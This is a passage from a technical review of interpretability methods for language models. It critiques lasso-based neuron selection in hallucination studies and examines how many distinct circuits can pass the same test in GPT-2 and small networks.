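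A stable set could still be the wrong one. In the statistical theory, the labels are a weighted sum of a few true variables plus noise, and the lasso succeeds if it selects exactly those variables. Whether it can do so depends mainly on the irrepresentable condition, which *Constraints and Conditions* (2016) gives in the form

‖Σ₂₁ Σ₁₁⁻¹ sign(β)‖∞ < 1

Here Σ₁₁ contains the covariances among the true variables, Σ₂₁ those between irrelevant and true variables, and β the true weights. To check an irrelevant variable, we predict it from the true ones with ordinary regression and add up the coefficients, reversing the sign of any that belongs to a true variable with a negative weight. The total must lie strictly between −1 and 1 for every irrelevant variable.

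Suppose the label is a₁ + a₂, where a₁ and a₂ are uncorrelated and standardized, and an irrelevant neuron a₃, also standardized, has a correlation of 0.6 with each. The two coefficients add up to 1.2, so the condition fails. If the lasso used only the true neurons, it would shrink both weights to 1 − λ and leave λa₁ + λa₂ unexplained. The covariance of a₃ with this remainder is 1.2λ, which exceeds λ, so a₃ enters the model. At λ = 0.1, the weights are 0.86, 0.86 and 0.07. Lowering λ shrinks the third weight proportionally but never makes it zero, and collecting more data doesn't help. The result is worse at high λ, where the lasso selects a₃ first because it has a larger covariance with the label than either true neuron.

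*Lasso-type recovery of sparse representations for high-dimensional data* (2008) cites three proofs that the lasso reliably finds the correct pattern only if the condition holds. It adds that the weights can still converge to their true values even if the condition fails, as they do in the example when λ shrinks. A cut-off could then remove a₃, but the lasso doesn't provide one.

Meeting the irrepresentable condition prevents false selections, but according to *Constraints and Conditions*, avoiding missed variables also requires every true effect to exceed a minimum size. Neither requirement is easy to meet with neurons. The irrepresentable condition becomes restrictive when there are many variables, and *A Selective Overview of Variable Selection in High Dimensional Feature Space* (2009) gives this as the reason the lasso tends to select many false ones. According to *The sparsity and bias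 of the Lasso selection in high-dimensional linear regression* (2008), there is also no clear way to verify the condition without already knowing the true set, apart from simple bounds on pairwise correlations. A behaviour such as hallucination may have no true set, since nothing guarantees that the labels follow a weighted sum of a few neurons.

### False selections without correlation

Su, Bogdan and Candès (2015), in *False Discoveries Occur Early on the Lasso Path*, show that the lasso often works poorly even when the predictors are independent and the true effects are strong. They simulated 1,010 observations of 1,000 independent predictors. The first 200 had a true weight of 4, the rest had a true weight of zero, and the noise had a standard deviation of 1. They then lowered λ from a high value and recorded the order in which the predictors entered the model.

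On average, only about 32 of the 200 true predictors entered the model before the first false one. When all 200 had entered, about 15% of the selected predictors were false. The data contained enough information to identify the true predictors, since ordinary regression without a penalty would have ranked all 200 at the top with near certainty.

Su and colleagues attribute the errors to shrinkage. The lasso underestimates the weights of the true predictors, so part of their effect remains unexplained and acts like extra noise. Some irrelevant predictors correlate with this remainder by chance, and the lasso can select them. This happens even when the labels contain no noise, but not with an L0 penalty.

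Their theorem applies when the true predictors make up a fixed fraction of all predictors, however small, so it is consistent with earlier proofs that the lasso recovers much sparser sets perfectly. Nobody knows which case describes the neurons behind a given behaviour, so the theorem makes it unsafe to assume that the first neurons to enter as λ falls are the ones behind the behaviour.

### The H-Neurons claim

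In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) used L1-penalised logistic regression to look for neurons that predict hallucination, meaning plausible but false answers. They sampled ten responses to each question in TriviaQA, a general-knowledge dataset, and kept 1,000 questions the model always answered correctly and 1,000 it always answered wrongly. GPT-4o marked the words that contained the answer itself.

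For every MLP neuron, they measured its share of the layer's output:

CETT = (length of the neuron's output vector) ÷ (length of the whole MLP's output vector)

They averaged this over the answer words and, separately, over the other words, so each response provided two training examples. Only the answer words of a false response counted as positive, so that the classifier wouldn't select neurons that respond to answers in general. The printed formula for the labels reverses true and false responses, but the text makes the intended labels clear.

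Gao and colleagues called the neurons with positive weights "H-Neurons". They chose the penalty strength that maximised the sum of the classifier's accuracy on held-out examples and the model's TriviaQA performance with the selected neurons suppressed. This criterion favours sets whose removal does little harm to TriviaQA performance, so good performance after suppression isn't independent evidence about the selected neurons.

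In six models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, H-Neurons made up between 0.001% and 0.035% of all neurons. In Gemma-3-4B, classifiers built on H-Neurons were more accurate than classifiers built on the same number of random neurons: 76.9% versus 62.0% on TriviaQA, 70.7% versus 59.7% on web questions from NQ-Open, 71.0% versus 56.0% on biomedical questions from BioASQ, and 71.9% versus 56.9% on questions about things that don't exist. Guessing would give 50%.

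In Gemma-3-4B, about 35 random neurons provide a surprisingly large share, almost half, of the improvement over guessing on TriviaQA that the same number of H-Neurons provide. This suggests that information about hallucination is widespread in the network. In that case, L1 would have many near-equivalent neurons to choose from. H-Neurons did better than random ones in 23 of the 24 comparisons. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B on non-existent things, where H-Neurons reached 43.1% and random neurons 50.6%. The paper nevertheless describes the advantage as consistent across all models and settings.

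Gao and colleagues also multiplied the activations of the H-Neurons by factors from 0 to 3. Larger factors generally made the models more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading context, abandon correct answers when challenged and obey harmful requests, though the increases weren't steady in every model. They conclude that the neurons control "over-compliance", a general tendency to satisfy the user at the expense of truth or safety. The paper describes a comparison with random neurons for detection but not for these interventions, and tripling the activations of other neurons might also make a model more compliant.

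### The same method under resampling

In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) repeated the selection in Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B, a medical model from the same family. They labelled whole responses with a simple text-matching rule and used a fixed penalty strength. Each model has 348,160 MLP neurons. In Gemma, the regression selected 9 on TriviaQA, 8 on BioASQ and 4 on NQ-Open.

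They measured detection with AUROC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random false response above a random correct one, where chance is 0.5. Gemma's classifiers scored 0.811 on TriviaQA, 0.974 on BioASQ and 0.628 on NQ-Open, so a very small set of neurons can predict hallucination well on the first two. The paper also claims larger margins than the original study on these two datasets, but the margins aren't comparable. Its own margin is AUROC minus 0.5, while the original figures it cites match the accuracy gap between H-Neurons and random neurons in Gemma-3-4B.

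Cavus and colleagues then tested whether other neurons could have served the same function as the selected ones. Their TriviaQA results come from a second run, which selected 10 neurons.

| Dataset | Neurons selected | Correlated above 0.7 with an unselected neuron | Average overlap between resamples | Also top-ranked under L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 10 | 7 | 0.47 | 10% |
| BioASQ | 8 | 8 | 0.69 | 25% |
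| NQ-Open | 4 | 4 | 0.45 | 0% |

Of the 22 selected neurons, 19 had a close partner outside the set. This supports the idea that L1 chose representatives from correlated groups, but there is no baseline for comparison. If most neurons in Gemma have such a partner, random neurons would give a similar result. Also, two neurons with a correlation of 0.7 share only about half of their variance, so the partner may not be an adequate substitute. Swapping each selected neuron for its partner and refitting the classifier would test this.

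The overlap figures compare fits on bootstrap resamples, which are datasets of the original size drawn with replacement from the original examples. For sets of equal size, an overlap of 0.47 means that two fits share about six of ten neurons, and 0.69 means that they share six or seven of eight. Two random selections would almost never share any, so the selection is far from random, even if much of each list depends on the sample. Each average comes from only five resamples, which give ten pairs that aren't independent of one another. Bootstrap samples also share many examples, so fits on entirely new questions could well overlap less.

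The low agreement with L2 is a sign of correlation, as Cavus and colleagues say, but it doesn't show that the L2 ranking is better. An L2 penalty spreads weight across a correlated group, so ten near-identical neurons might each get a tenth of the weight and rank below a weaker neuron that isn't correlated with any others.

The most convincing evidence against a unique set of neurons comes from testing classifiers on datasets they weren't trained on. The neurons selected on NQ-Open and BioASQ don't overlap at all, yet the NQ-Open classifier reached an AUROC of 0.809 on BioASQ. The TriviaQA classifier scored 0.721 on NQ-Open, slightly better than the 0.702 of NQ-Open's own classifier in the same comparison. Different neurons can evidently carry much of the same signal. NQ-Open's own classifier scored well below 0.702 in the main experiment, at 0.628, and the paper attributes the difference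 to variation in the L1 selection between runs.

Gemma's TriviaQA and BioASQ sets share four neurons, and one of these, neuron 4146 in layer 16, also appears in MedGemma's BioASQ set. Chance can't plausibly explain this overlap, although the neuron may still be standing in for a larger group of correlated neurons. No neuron appears in all three of Gemma's sets.

The signal may not extend much beyond factual questions. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, tested five models on six domains, including law, finance, moral reasoning and code vulnerabilities. The average AUROC was 0.783 within a domain and 0.563 when the classifier was tested on a different one. The transfers between the three question sets in Gemma average higher, at 0.73, probably because those sets are more alike.

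### The causal claim

Cavus and colleagues also set the selected neurons to zero, or doubled them, and measured the share of questions the model answered correctly. For comparison, they did the same to an equal number of random neurons from the same layers.

| Model and dataset | Unmodified | Selected neurons at zero | Selected neurons doubled | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, TriviaQA | 0.496 | 0.472 | 0.490 | 0.482 |
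| MedGemma 4B, BioASQ | 0.486 | 0.477 | 0.467 | 0.504 |

The paper reports that suppressing the selected neurons has a significant effect that suppressing random neurons doesn't reproduce. However, its significance test compares the suppressed model with the unmodified one, not with the random control. On TriviaQA, suppressing the selected neurons lowered accuracy by 2.4 percentage points, and suppressing random ones lowered it by 1.4. The one-point difference is five questions out of 500, and the paper reports no test of it. In MedGemma, suppressing random neurons changed accuracy by 1.8 points, twice as much as suppressing the selected ones, and in the opposite direction.

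Nine random neurons out of 348,160 are unlikely to matter for accuracy on TriviaQA. The 1.4-point change more likely reflects how much the score varies for other reasons. If so, the effect of the selected neurons isn't clearly larger than the noise. Repeating the control with many random sets would show how often one lowers accuracy by 2.4 points or more. Cavus and colleagues also propose a stricter control that uses neurons highly correlated with the selected ones, but leave it for future work.

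Suppressing these neurons lowered accuracy, which is also unexpected if they cause false answers. The over-compliance account could explain the drop if suppression made the model refuse to answer more often, since the scoring rule counts refusals as wrong. Counting refusals and false answers separately would show whether this happened. The study confirms that small sets of neurons can predict hallucination, but it doesn't establish that the selected neurons control it.

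### Elastic net and stability selection in practice

In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce this arbitrariness while looking for neurons behind false references. They asked language models for academic references and checked the title, authors, year, venue and DOI separately. For Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, they then fitted a logistic regression for each field on the CETT values of 1,769,472 neurons.

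They replaced the pure L1 penalty with an elastic net with an L1 share of 0.8. This mix gives near-duplicates modest protection. In the two-unit example, with the L1 part held at 0.1, it gives μ = 0.025 and keeps the second unit if its relative effect is above 0.82.

They also used stability selection, a method Meinshausen and Bühlmann introduced in 2010. They repeated the fit on 20 random halves of the data and kept only neurons that appeared in more than 60% of the fits. After dropping neurons with negative weights, they had 224 for titles, 78 for authors, 129 for years, 51 for venues and 30 for DOIs.

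Stability selection comes with a limit on the expected number of false selections:

expected false selections ≤ q² / ((2π − 1) × p)

Here q is the average number of neurons selected per fit, π is the threshold and p is the number of candidates. With π = 0.6 and p = 1,769,472, the limit is below one when q is below about 595. Chen, Quan and colleagues report that the limit is well below one. The formula assumes that all irrelevant neurons are equally likely to be selected, which is doubtful when some of them correlate strongly with relevant ones.

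They also repeated the procedure with shuffled labels, and no neuron passed the threshold. This is good evidence that the selected neurons carry some signal, but the test can't show that they were a better choice than their correlated neighbours, because shuffling removes the neighbours' signal too.

Stability selection can miss important neurons when they are correlated. If two identical neurons each appear in half of the fits, both miss a 60% threshold, while a weaker neuron with no duplicate could pass. *Cluster Stability Selection* calls this vote-splitting and shows that it can push the most useful predictors down the ranking. Adding a squared penalty helps because near-duplicates then tend to be selected together, but with an L1 share of 0.8 some vote-splitting probably remains. A neuron's absence from the stable list is therefore only weak evidence that it is irrelevant.

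The intervention results are mixed. The table gives the percentage of correct entries when the neurons selected for each field were set to zero.

| Field | Unmodified | Field's neurons at zero | Random neurons at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 76.3 | 82.8 | 59.9 |
| Authors | 17.5 | 23.7 | 15.3 |
| Year | 48.5 | 46.5 | 40.8 |
| Venue | 41.2 | 35.1 | 35.2 |
| DOI | 54.6 | 55.2 | 49.1 |

Suppression helped with titles and authors, made almost no difference to DOIs, and made results worse for years and venues. It beat the random control in four of the five fields, with a p-value of 0.062. Each condition used only about 100 references, so the 6.5-point gain for titles amounts to six or seven references. Zeroing a few random neurons also lowered title accuracy by 16 points, which is hard to explain unless the measurements are very noisy.

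Multiplying the neurons by four lowered accuracy in all five target fields, but there was no random control for amplification. The damage also wasn't always specific to the target. Amplifying the title neurons reduced accuracy to 4.7% on titles, zero on authors and 2.4% on DOIs, much as a general breakdown of the model would.

A separate experiment gives stronger evidence that the fields differ. Chen, Quan and colleagues trained L2-penalised classifiers on complete hidden states. These scored between 0.81 and 0.92 on the field they were trained on, but only 0.46 to 0.59 on the others. Arbitrary selection among neurons can't explain that result, because these classifiers used every neuron.

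### L1 regression between components

Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, use the regression to predict the activations of later components from those of earlier ones, rather than to predict a label as in the hallucination studies. Their method, CircuitLasso, draws an edge wherever a weight is not zero. Each edge points from the earlier component to the later one, following the order of computation. The method needs one forward pass per prompt to record the activations and no interventions, so it is practical for SAE features, where the number of possible edges is enormous.

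Yin and colleagues tested CircuitLasso on 17 transformers with known circuits from the InterpBench benchmark. Its results differed from the true circuits by an average of 3.16 edges, compared with 2.98 for EAP-IG and 3.61 for EAP. CircuitLasso took 16 seconds on average, EAP-IG 49 and EAP 34. About 81% of CircuitLasso's errors were missing edges. An L1 penalty that drops one of two similar inputs would cause missing edges, but 75% of EAP-IG's errors were also missing edges, so the penalty is probably not the main cause.

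The results on real language models are harder to judge. In GPT-2 small, CircuitLasso linked a late feature for words ending in "-self" to an earlier feature for hunger and thirst. Yin and colleagues call this link spurious and suggest that the two ideas often occur in the same sentences in the data. Because a regression on recorded activations can't distinguish such a co-occurrence from a connection the model uses, they describe their circuits as maps of dependency and warn against reading the weights as causal effects.

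The "-self" concept appears in the circuit at every layer from 8 to 12, as expected if the residual stream carries it upwards. If a regression included features from several of these layers, its inputs would contain correlated near-copies, and L1 might keep whichever fits best by a small margin. For SAE features, CircuitLasso avoids this by fitting each pair of layers separately, but a feature may then appear to depend directly on a distant layer when the information actually passed through the layers between.

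Near-copies can matter less when the goal is practical. In one test, a classifier on Pythia-70M learned to predict professions from short biographies in which profession was correlated with gender. It was right only 61.9% of the time on balanced data. Yin and colleagues ranked the SAE features by their L1 weights, picked out those related to gender by hand, and set them to zero, which raised accuracy to 90.5%. Accuracy rose further to 94.2% when they retrained the classifier, even though retraining could have given weight to unselected copies of the gender features. After retraining, gender could be predicted from the classifier's representation only 50.6% of the time, close to chance.

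## Different circuits that pass the same test

When two units are interchangeable, an L1 search may keep either one. Whole circuits can be interchangeable in the same way, and a researcher who has found one that passes a test usually can't tell how many others would pass. In very small networks, researchers can count them.

### Counting every circuit in a small network

Méloux and colleagues trained a toy network with six hidden neurons on XOR, a function that returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They ran every possible circuit with all other neurons and connections deleted, and found 85 that gave the right answer on all the validation data.

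The count includes every circuit with zero error, not only the minimal ones, so some of the 85 may be copies of others with a useless connection added. The test is also easy to pass because, apart from some random noise, XOR has only four possible inputs, and the answer to each is 0 or 1.

A single circuit can also have several interpretations. Méloux and colleagues tried to describe each neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, by treating its low activations as 0 and its high activations as 1. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 1 when both are. With a cut-off of 0.25 the neuron is an OR gate, and with a cut-off of 0.75 it is an AND gate. Both descriptions fit the activations, and later neurons may be consistent with either. The 85 circuits averaged about 536 consistent interpretations each.

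They also worked in the other direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons that might carry them out. They tested each match by changing the neurons' activations and checking whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm, so even a perfect score on this test didn't single out one explanation.

The number of interpretations grew quickly with network size. With two neurons per hidden layer, the median network had 38 interpretations across all its circuits. With five, it had 910,000, although Méloux and colleagues tested only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates. A language model performs far more than four tasks with the same weights, so it might have fewer interpretations. However,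 a larger network that classified handwritten zeros and ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. None of these networks was a transformer.

### Searching again with a penalty on overlap

Chen and colleagues looked for alternative circuits in GPT-2 small by making the search avoid the edges it had already found. They began with an ordinary run of DiscoGP, with gates on edges only and zeros as replacement values. Its loss combines the task error, a sparsity penalty and a completeness term, which favours circuits whose removal breaks the task. They then searched again with one more term:

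λₒ × (sum of σ(α) over the edges of the first circuit) ÷ (number of edges in the model)

If λₛ is the strength of the sparsity penalty and the model has n edges, a new edge adds a penalty of λₛ/n and an edge from the first circuit adds (λₛ + λₒ)/n. The search can still keep such an edge, but only if it improves the rest of the objective enough to offset the larger penalty.

For IOI, this yielded two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Both produced the correct name in every test sentence. They shared 96 edges, an overlap of 4.1%, which Chen and colleagues describe as close to chance.

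The second circuit contains a reported 3.97% of the model's edges, so a random set of that size would include about 0.0397 × 1,158 = 46 of the first circuit's edges. The overlap would then be 46 ÷ 2,401, or 1.9%. The two circuits actually share twice as many edges, and random selection would rarely differ from 46 by more than about 13. The circuits are very different, but they share more edges than chance explains, even though the search penalized every shared edge.

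Without the overlap penalty, separate runs share many more edges. Two runs that differed only in their seed selected 897 and 971 edges and shared 292, an overlap of 18.5%. By chance, they would share about 27. On the other tasks, including grammar questions and completing Python documentation, pairs of circuits found with the overlap penalty overlapped by 5.1% to 11.0%.

The two IOI circuits overlap much more when compared as lists of heads and MLPs, at 64.2%. This is weak evidence of a common mechanism, because each circuit touches about 70% of all components, and two random lists of that length would overlap by about 54%.

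### Twenty circuits and their common core

Chen and colleagues then collected 20 circuits for IOI with the overlap penalty and 20 with different seeds only.

| | Seeds only | Overlap penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of edges | 987 | 929 |
| Average accuracy | 99.95% | 99.59% |
| Edges in all 20 circuits | 20 | 11 |
| Edges in at least one circuit | 6,560 | 7,382 |

With the overlap penalty, the edges common to all 20 circuits make up 0.15% of the edges that appear in any of them. Chen and colleagues conclude that the circuits don't converge on a common core. This percentage is hard to interpret because adding circuits can lower it but never raise it. Twenty random sets of this size would have no edges common to all of them, and together they would cover about 14,300 edges, nearly twice as many as the 20 circuits do. The number of common edges fell to 11 at the sixteenth circuit and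 was still 11 at the twentieth.

The model still chose the correct name in over 90% of sentences when everything except those 11 edges was set to zero. The 20 circuits may therefore be mostly one small circuit with different additions. Chen and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the extra edges may be noise.

A search of all subsets of the 11 edges found three edges that together reach 86.7% accuracy without the other eight. They form a chain from the embedding to the first MLP, then to head 7 in layer 10, then to the output. The edge into the head supplies only its values, which carry the information the head copies. The head's queries and keys receive nothing, so it cannot attend more to one token than another and probably averages over all of them.

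Wang and colleagues had classified this head as a "Negative Name Mover", meaning that it lowers the score of the names it attends to. If it averaged over the whole sentence, it would lower the repeated name's score twice and the other name's score once, leaving the other name, which is the correct answer, ahead. If this explanation is right, the three edges solve IOI by counting names, using a head that normally lowers the correct answer's score.

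In the full model, removing any one of the three edges left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two lowered it to about 31%. Since the edges form a chain, removing one should already block it, so the damage from removing a second must involve other parts of the model.

### Does the theory guarantee alternatives?

Chen and colleagues also offer a proof that circuits with little overlap can perform the same task. It assumes that each edge adds a fixed amount to every output score, so a circuit's effect is the sum of its edges' amounts. If there are more possible circuits than distinguishable sums, two circuits must have nearly the same sum. Both circuits then give the same answer, provided the right answer leads by a wide enough margin. A further counting argument shows when the two circuits can also have little overlap.

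Some pair of circuits is guaranteed to match on every prompt only if there are more circuits than possible combinations of scores, and each added prompt increases the number of combinations. In the proof, each head and each MLP has one edge, so GPT-2 small has 156 edges and fewer than 10⁴⁷ possible circuits. Suppose each score can take 100 distinguishable values and each prompt has two scores, one per name. Twelve prompts then allow 10⁴⁸ combinations, so a match is no longer guaranteed. In the finer graph of about 32,500 edges, there are roughly 10¹⁹³⁷ circuits with 1,000 edges, and 485 prompts allow more combinations than that.

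Two circuits can also match each other without either matching the model. The proof assumes that both circuits' scores stay close to the full model's, but a search has to establish this. The proof also leaves out normalisation and treats the effects of edges as additive even when about 97% of the edges are missing. The theorem explains how alternative circuits could arise, but the evidence that GPT-2 has them comes from the experiments.

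### A lenient test

A circuit passes the IOI test if it gives the correct name a higher probability than the other name. It can pass even if the two probabilities are nearly equal or its most likely next word is neither name. Because the test requires so little on each prompt, many different masks can pass it.

Chen and colleagues ran Edge Pruning with two objectives and compared circuits from different seeds. When the objective was the choice between the two names, the least similar pair of IOI circuits overlapped by 6.4%. When it was the KL divergence from the full model over the whole vocabulary, the least similar pair overlapped by 34.0%. On the Python task, the lowest overlaps were 10.9% and 34.4%, respectively. The KL circuits were larger, but still far too small to overlap this much by chance.

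Chen and colleagues think the higher figures reflect only apparent stability, because every run could keep the same edges to match the rest of the vocabulary. The stricter test may also have ruled out circuits that the lenient one accepts. Comparing only the edges whose removal lowers the score on names would help decide between the two explanations.

The choice of replacement values also affects how much circuits vary between runs. Chen and colleagues ran ACDC several times on IOI with the same threshold, changing only the order in which it visited the heads within a layer. With values from partner prompts, 174 of the 608 edges that appeared in any run appeared in all of them (29%), compared with 302 of 6,951 (4%) with zeros. Zeros are the harsher test, but they put the model in an artificial state, and a circuit that works in that state may have little to do with how the full model gets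 its answer.

### Do different circuits compute the same thing?

Two circuits with few edges in common could still carry out the same computation, and Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that they usually do. They used a copying task in which a prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten distracting words and then the first five words again. The model has to continue with the target. The task is the same whether the words are common or rare, so they built a separate dataset for each of four word-frequency bands, plus a mixed one.

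They ran ACDC on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, three times for each dataset with new words each time, which gave 75 circuits. Circuits from the same word-frequency band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands. In the largest model, the average overlap was 38.5% within bands and 36.6% between them. Rare words also gave larger circuits in all but the smallest model. A researcher who compared only the edges might conclude that the models process rare and common words differently.

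The circuits' performance suggests otherwise. In the largest model, they averaged 88% accuracy on the band used to find them and 86% on the others. In every model except the smallest, the edges that appeared in at least three of the five datasets recovered nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy. Only 1 to 2% of the edges specific to one band turned up in all three runs, so most of them seem to be products of chance in the search.

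One of Bayat Makou and colleagues' main statistics is that "band-specific" edges help other bands almost as much as their own, but this seems only to repeat their finding that whole circuits work on other bands. In the largest model, adding these edges to those shared by all five datasets raised accuracy by 0.756, the entire gap between the shared edges and the full circuit. The researchers find elsewhere that edges unique to one band add almost nothing, so the "band-specific" edges seem to include every circuit edge not shared by all five datasets.

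In the largest model, circuits found on rarer words scored 92.1% on more common ones, but circuits found on common words scored only 71.7% on rarer ones, a difference the averages don't show. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the larger size of the circuits for rare words. On a second task, subject–verb agreement, the rare-word circuits weren't consistently larger, and the common-word circuits transferred better in four of the five models.

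The researchers copied the residual stream at the last token from a prompt in one band to a prompt in another. Except in the smallest model, the output then switched to the first prompt's target at least 94% of the time, as often as when both prompts came from the same band. These figures come from the layer where copying worked best, which in several models was the last or nearly the last, where the stream probably already contains the answer. The result shows that the models represent the answer in the same way for rare and common words, but it is weaker evidence about how the models find the answer.

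To check their method, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two rules. After one cue, the model had to copy a word from the prompt, and after the other it had to recall a memorised pair. In six models, switching off attention heads in the later layers damaged only copying, and switching off MLPs damaged only recall. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 79% and circuits for different rules by 21%. A circuit's edges outside the shared core didn't help with the other rule. The method can therefore detect a difference in mechanism when the two rules require different answers. But two different mechanisms that both copy correctly would pass the same transfer tests, so passing them doesn't establish that the circuits share a mechanism.

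### The reply from a grid of settings

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) disputes that alternative circuits are interchangeable. Mahale asks whether two competent auditors would give the same explanation of a model if they had to file one, as they might under the EU's AI Act. Mahale searched for IOI circuits in GPT-2 small with 15,840 combinations of published settings, including the attribution method, replacement value, score, size threshold and prompts. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit.

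A fixed rule turned each circuit into a short statement about its size and the layers it mainly used. Two randomly chosen combinations gave different statements 73% of the time. Differences in circuit size explain much of this. For pairs of circuits of the same size, statements about layers alone differed 27% of the time, compared with 38% for random circuits. Researchers using different but defensible settings can still locate the same behaviour in early layers or in late ones.

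The median overlap between circuits was 4%. This number depends partly on the circuits' sizes, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges. Almost a fifth of all pairs combine a 10-edge circuit with a 10,000-edge one, and such a pair can't overlap by more than 0.1%. The average overlap was 14%, about 45 times what Mahale calculates for random circuits of the median size.

To test whether the circuits were interchangeable, Mahale recorded which examples each one got right. Two circuits agreed on 60% of examples on average. Some agreement is inevitable, so Mahale corrected for it with Cohen's kappa:

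kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 when two circuits always succeed and fail together, and 0 when their agreement is no better than chance, given their accuracies. Here it was 0.015. Mahale concludes that the circuits aren't samples from a group of circuits that all do the same thing.

However, many of these circuits don't do the task. At some sizes their average accuracy was 51%, and two circuits that are close to guessing will naturally disagree. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared circuits that all kept at least 80% of the full model's accuracy in every model but the smallest. A direct reply to them would need circuits that work equally well.

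Mahale reports that kappa stayed between 0.016 and 0.047 at every circuit size, including those where accuracy reached 95%. If two circuits with 95% accuracy make unrelated mistakes, they agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of examples, but kappa is still 0. Someone who only wants correct answers could use either one almost interchangeably. But if both used the same mechanism, we would expect some examples to be hard for both, so the low kappa is evidence against a shared mechanism. The errors could also come from the replacement values. Running one circuit with two kinds of replacement values would show how low kappa can fall when the circuit doesn't change.

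The agreement that Bayat Makou and colleagues report has the same weakness. In the four larger models, pairs of circuits agreed on 78 to 93% of examples. Given the circuits' average accuracies, they would agree on about 79 to 92% if their mistakes were unrelated. These circuits may therefore differ in their mistakes as much as Mahale's do, and the raw agreement is no evidence that they compute the answer in the same way.

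### One dataset, several mechanisms

Circuits can also differ because a model may not use the same mechanism for every prompt in a dataset. Bayat Makou and colleagues describe work by Franco and colleagues, who traced a separate IOI circuit for every prompt in three language models. The circuits fell into families that corresponded to the prompts' sentence templates. Even a head that appeared in several families, such as a Name Mover, could carry different internal signals in each.

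A search over a mixed dataset averages these families together. Suppose opening an edge's gate lowers the error at a rate of 0.4 on 20% of the prompts and has no effect on the rest. The average rate is 0.08, so a search with λ = 0.1 closes the gate. A search on only those 20% would keep it open. If such prompts made up 30% of another sample, the average would be 0.12 and the gate would stay open. The two samples would give different circuits even though the model handles each kind of prompt the same way in both.

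Chen and colleagues encountered this with their three-edge circuit. When they excluded all three edges from the search, it found no circuit with more than 80% accuracy on IOI. They then split the sentences into two templates, one where the correct name comes first, as in the sentence about Mary and John, and one where it comes second. On each template separately, the search found accurate circuits that used less than 3.5% of the model and none of the three edges. They take this as evidence that no component is indispensable.

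Splitting the data also makes the task easier. When the correct name always comes first, a circuit can output the first name every time without detecting which name is repeated. The mixed dataset rules out this shortcut. Testing each circuit on the other template would reveal the shortcut, since a circuit that relies on position would output the wrong name nearly every time.

### Redundancy, a loose test or an unstable search

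Different circuits may pass the same test because the model has several ways to do the task, because the test accepts circuits that the model doesn't use, or because the search stops at a set with arbitrary extra edges. Bayat Makou and colleagues make a similar distinction and acknowledge that establishing redundancy in the model would require experiments that disable several of its circuits. The same uncertainty applies to the heads whose labels changed between seeds in causal head gating.

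One way to study the search is to repeat it on the same prompts, changing only the seed. If the runs disagree, that doesn't necessarily mean the search is at fault, because even a perfect search has to choose between two equally good routes. If one run ends with a clearly lower loss, the others stopped too early. If the losses are equal, the next step is to remove edges from each circuit one at a time until every remaining edge is needed to pass the test. Circuits that become more alike in the process differed mainly in their extra edges. The 20 IOI circuits are good candidates for this because they average over 900 edges, and 11 of those are enough for 90% accuracy. Keeping only the edges that most runs select takes less compute, and in Bayat Makou and colleagues' experiments it raised accuracy by about five percentage points. When the model really has redundant routes, though, a majority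 vote can mix parts of different routes or drop them all.

A researcher can check whether a test was too loose by scoring the circuits already found on a stricter one, without searching again. The stricter test might measure how well each circuit matches the full output distribution, use new sentence templates, or use a different replacement value. If only one of two circuits still passes, the first test was too weak to distinguish them. If both pass, the model may really have two routes to the same output, or the new test may also be too weak.

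Evidence of redundancy has to come from the full model. As in the two-route model, removing either of two independent routes should do little harm, while removing both should break the task. The Name Movers in GPT-2 small and their backups nearly fit this pattern, but the two circuits that Chen and colleagues found for IOI don't. Removing either one lowered accuracy to about 46%, even though most of the other circuit remained.

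The 96 shared edges might explain this, because removing either circuit also removes them. A more informative experiment would keep the shared edges and test the model three times: without the 1,062 edges found only in the first circuit, without the 1,193 found only in the second, and without both groups. If accuracy collapsed only when both groups were removed, the model would have two partly separate routes that both use the shared edges. If accuracy stayed high in all three tests, the shared edges and the rest of the model could do the task without either group. If removing one group were enough to break the task, the other circuit could not compensate in the full model, even though it chooses the right name every time when run alone.

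## Small circuits that do not work as the model does

Each of the two IOI circuits that Chen and colleagues found works alone, but neither makes up for the loss of the other in the full model. One possible reason is that components receive different inputs when a circuit runs alone, so they may compute different things than they do in the model. A search over many masks can settle on one where these changes happen to give the right answer, and the mask then creates the behaviour instead of locating the components that produce it in the model.

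### Cancellation

Suppose four components contribute +4, −3, +1 and −1 to the logit difference, for a total of +1. If removed components are replaced with zero, the third component alone also gives +1. It matches the output exactly with a penalty of λ instead of 4λ, so it scores better than the full set, even though it leaves out the two components with the largest contributions in magnitude.

A necessity test doesn't reveal the omission. Removing the third component from the full model leaves a total of 4 − 3 − 1 = 0, so necessity is 1 − 0/1, or 100%. The set therefore gets perfect scores for both sufficiency and necessity, even though it omits most of the computation.

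The omission shows up when the inputs change. Suppose that on a new kind of prompt the first component contributes +2 and the others stay the same. The model's total is now −1, so it picks the wrong name. But the circuit's total is still +1, so anyone relying on it would expect the model to answer correctly.

Contributions vary across real prompts, and a set has to match the total on every prompt, which rules out many accidental matches. But in a network with thousands of components, there are far more sets to choose from.

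### Masks on random networks

With enough components, a search can find a set that does a task the network never learned. For example, 20 random numbers between −1 and 1 have about a million subsets. Most of the subset sums fall in a range about 5 wide, so the typical gap between neighbouring sums is around 0.000005, and some subset will come very close to almost any target in that range.

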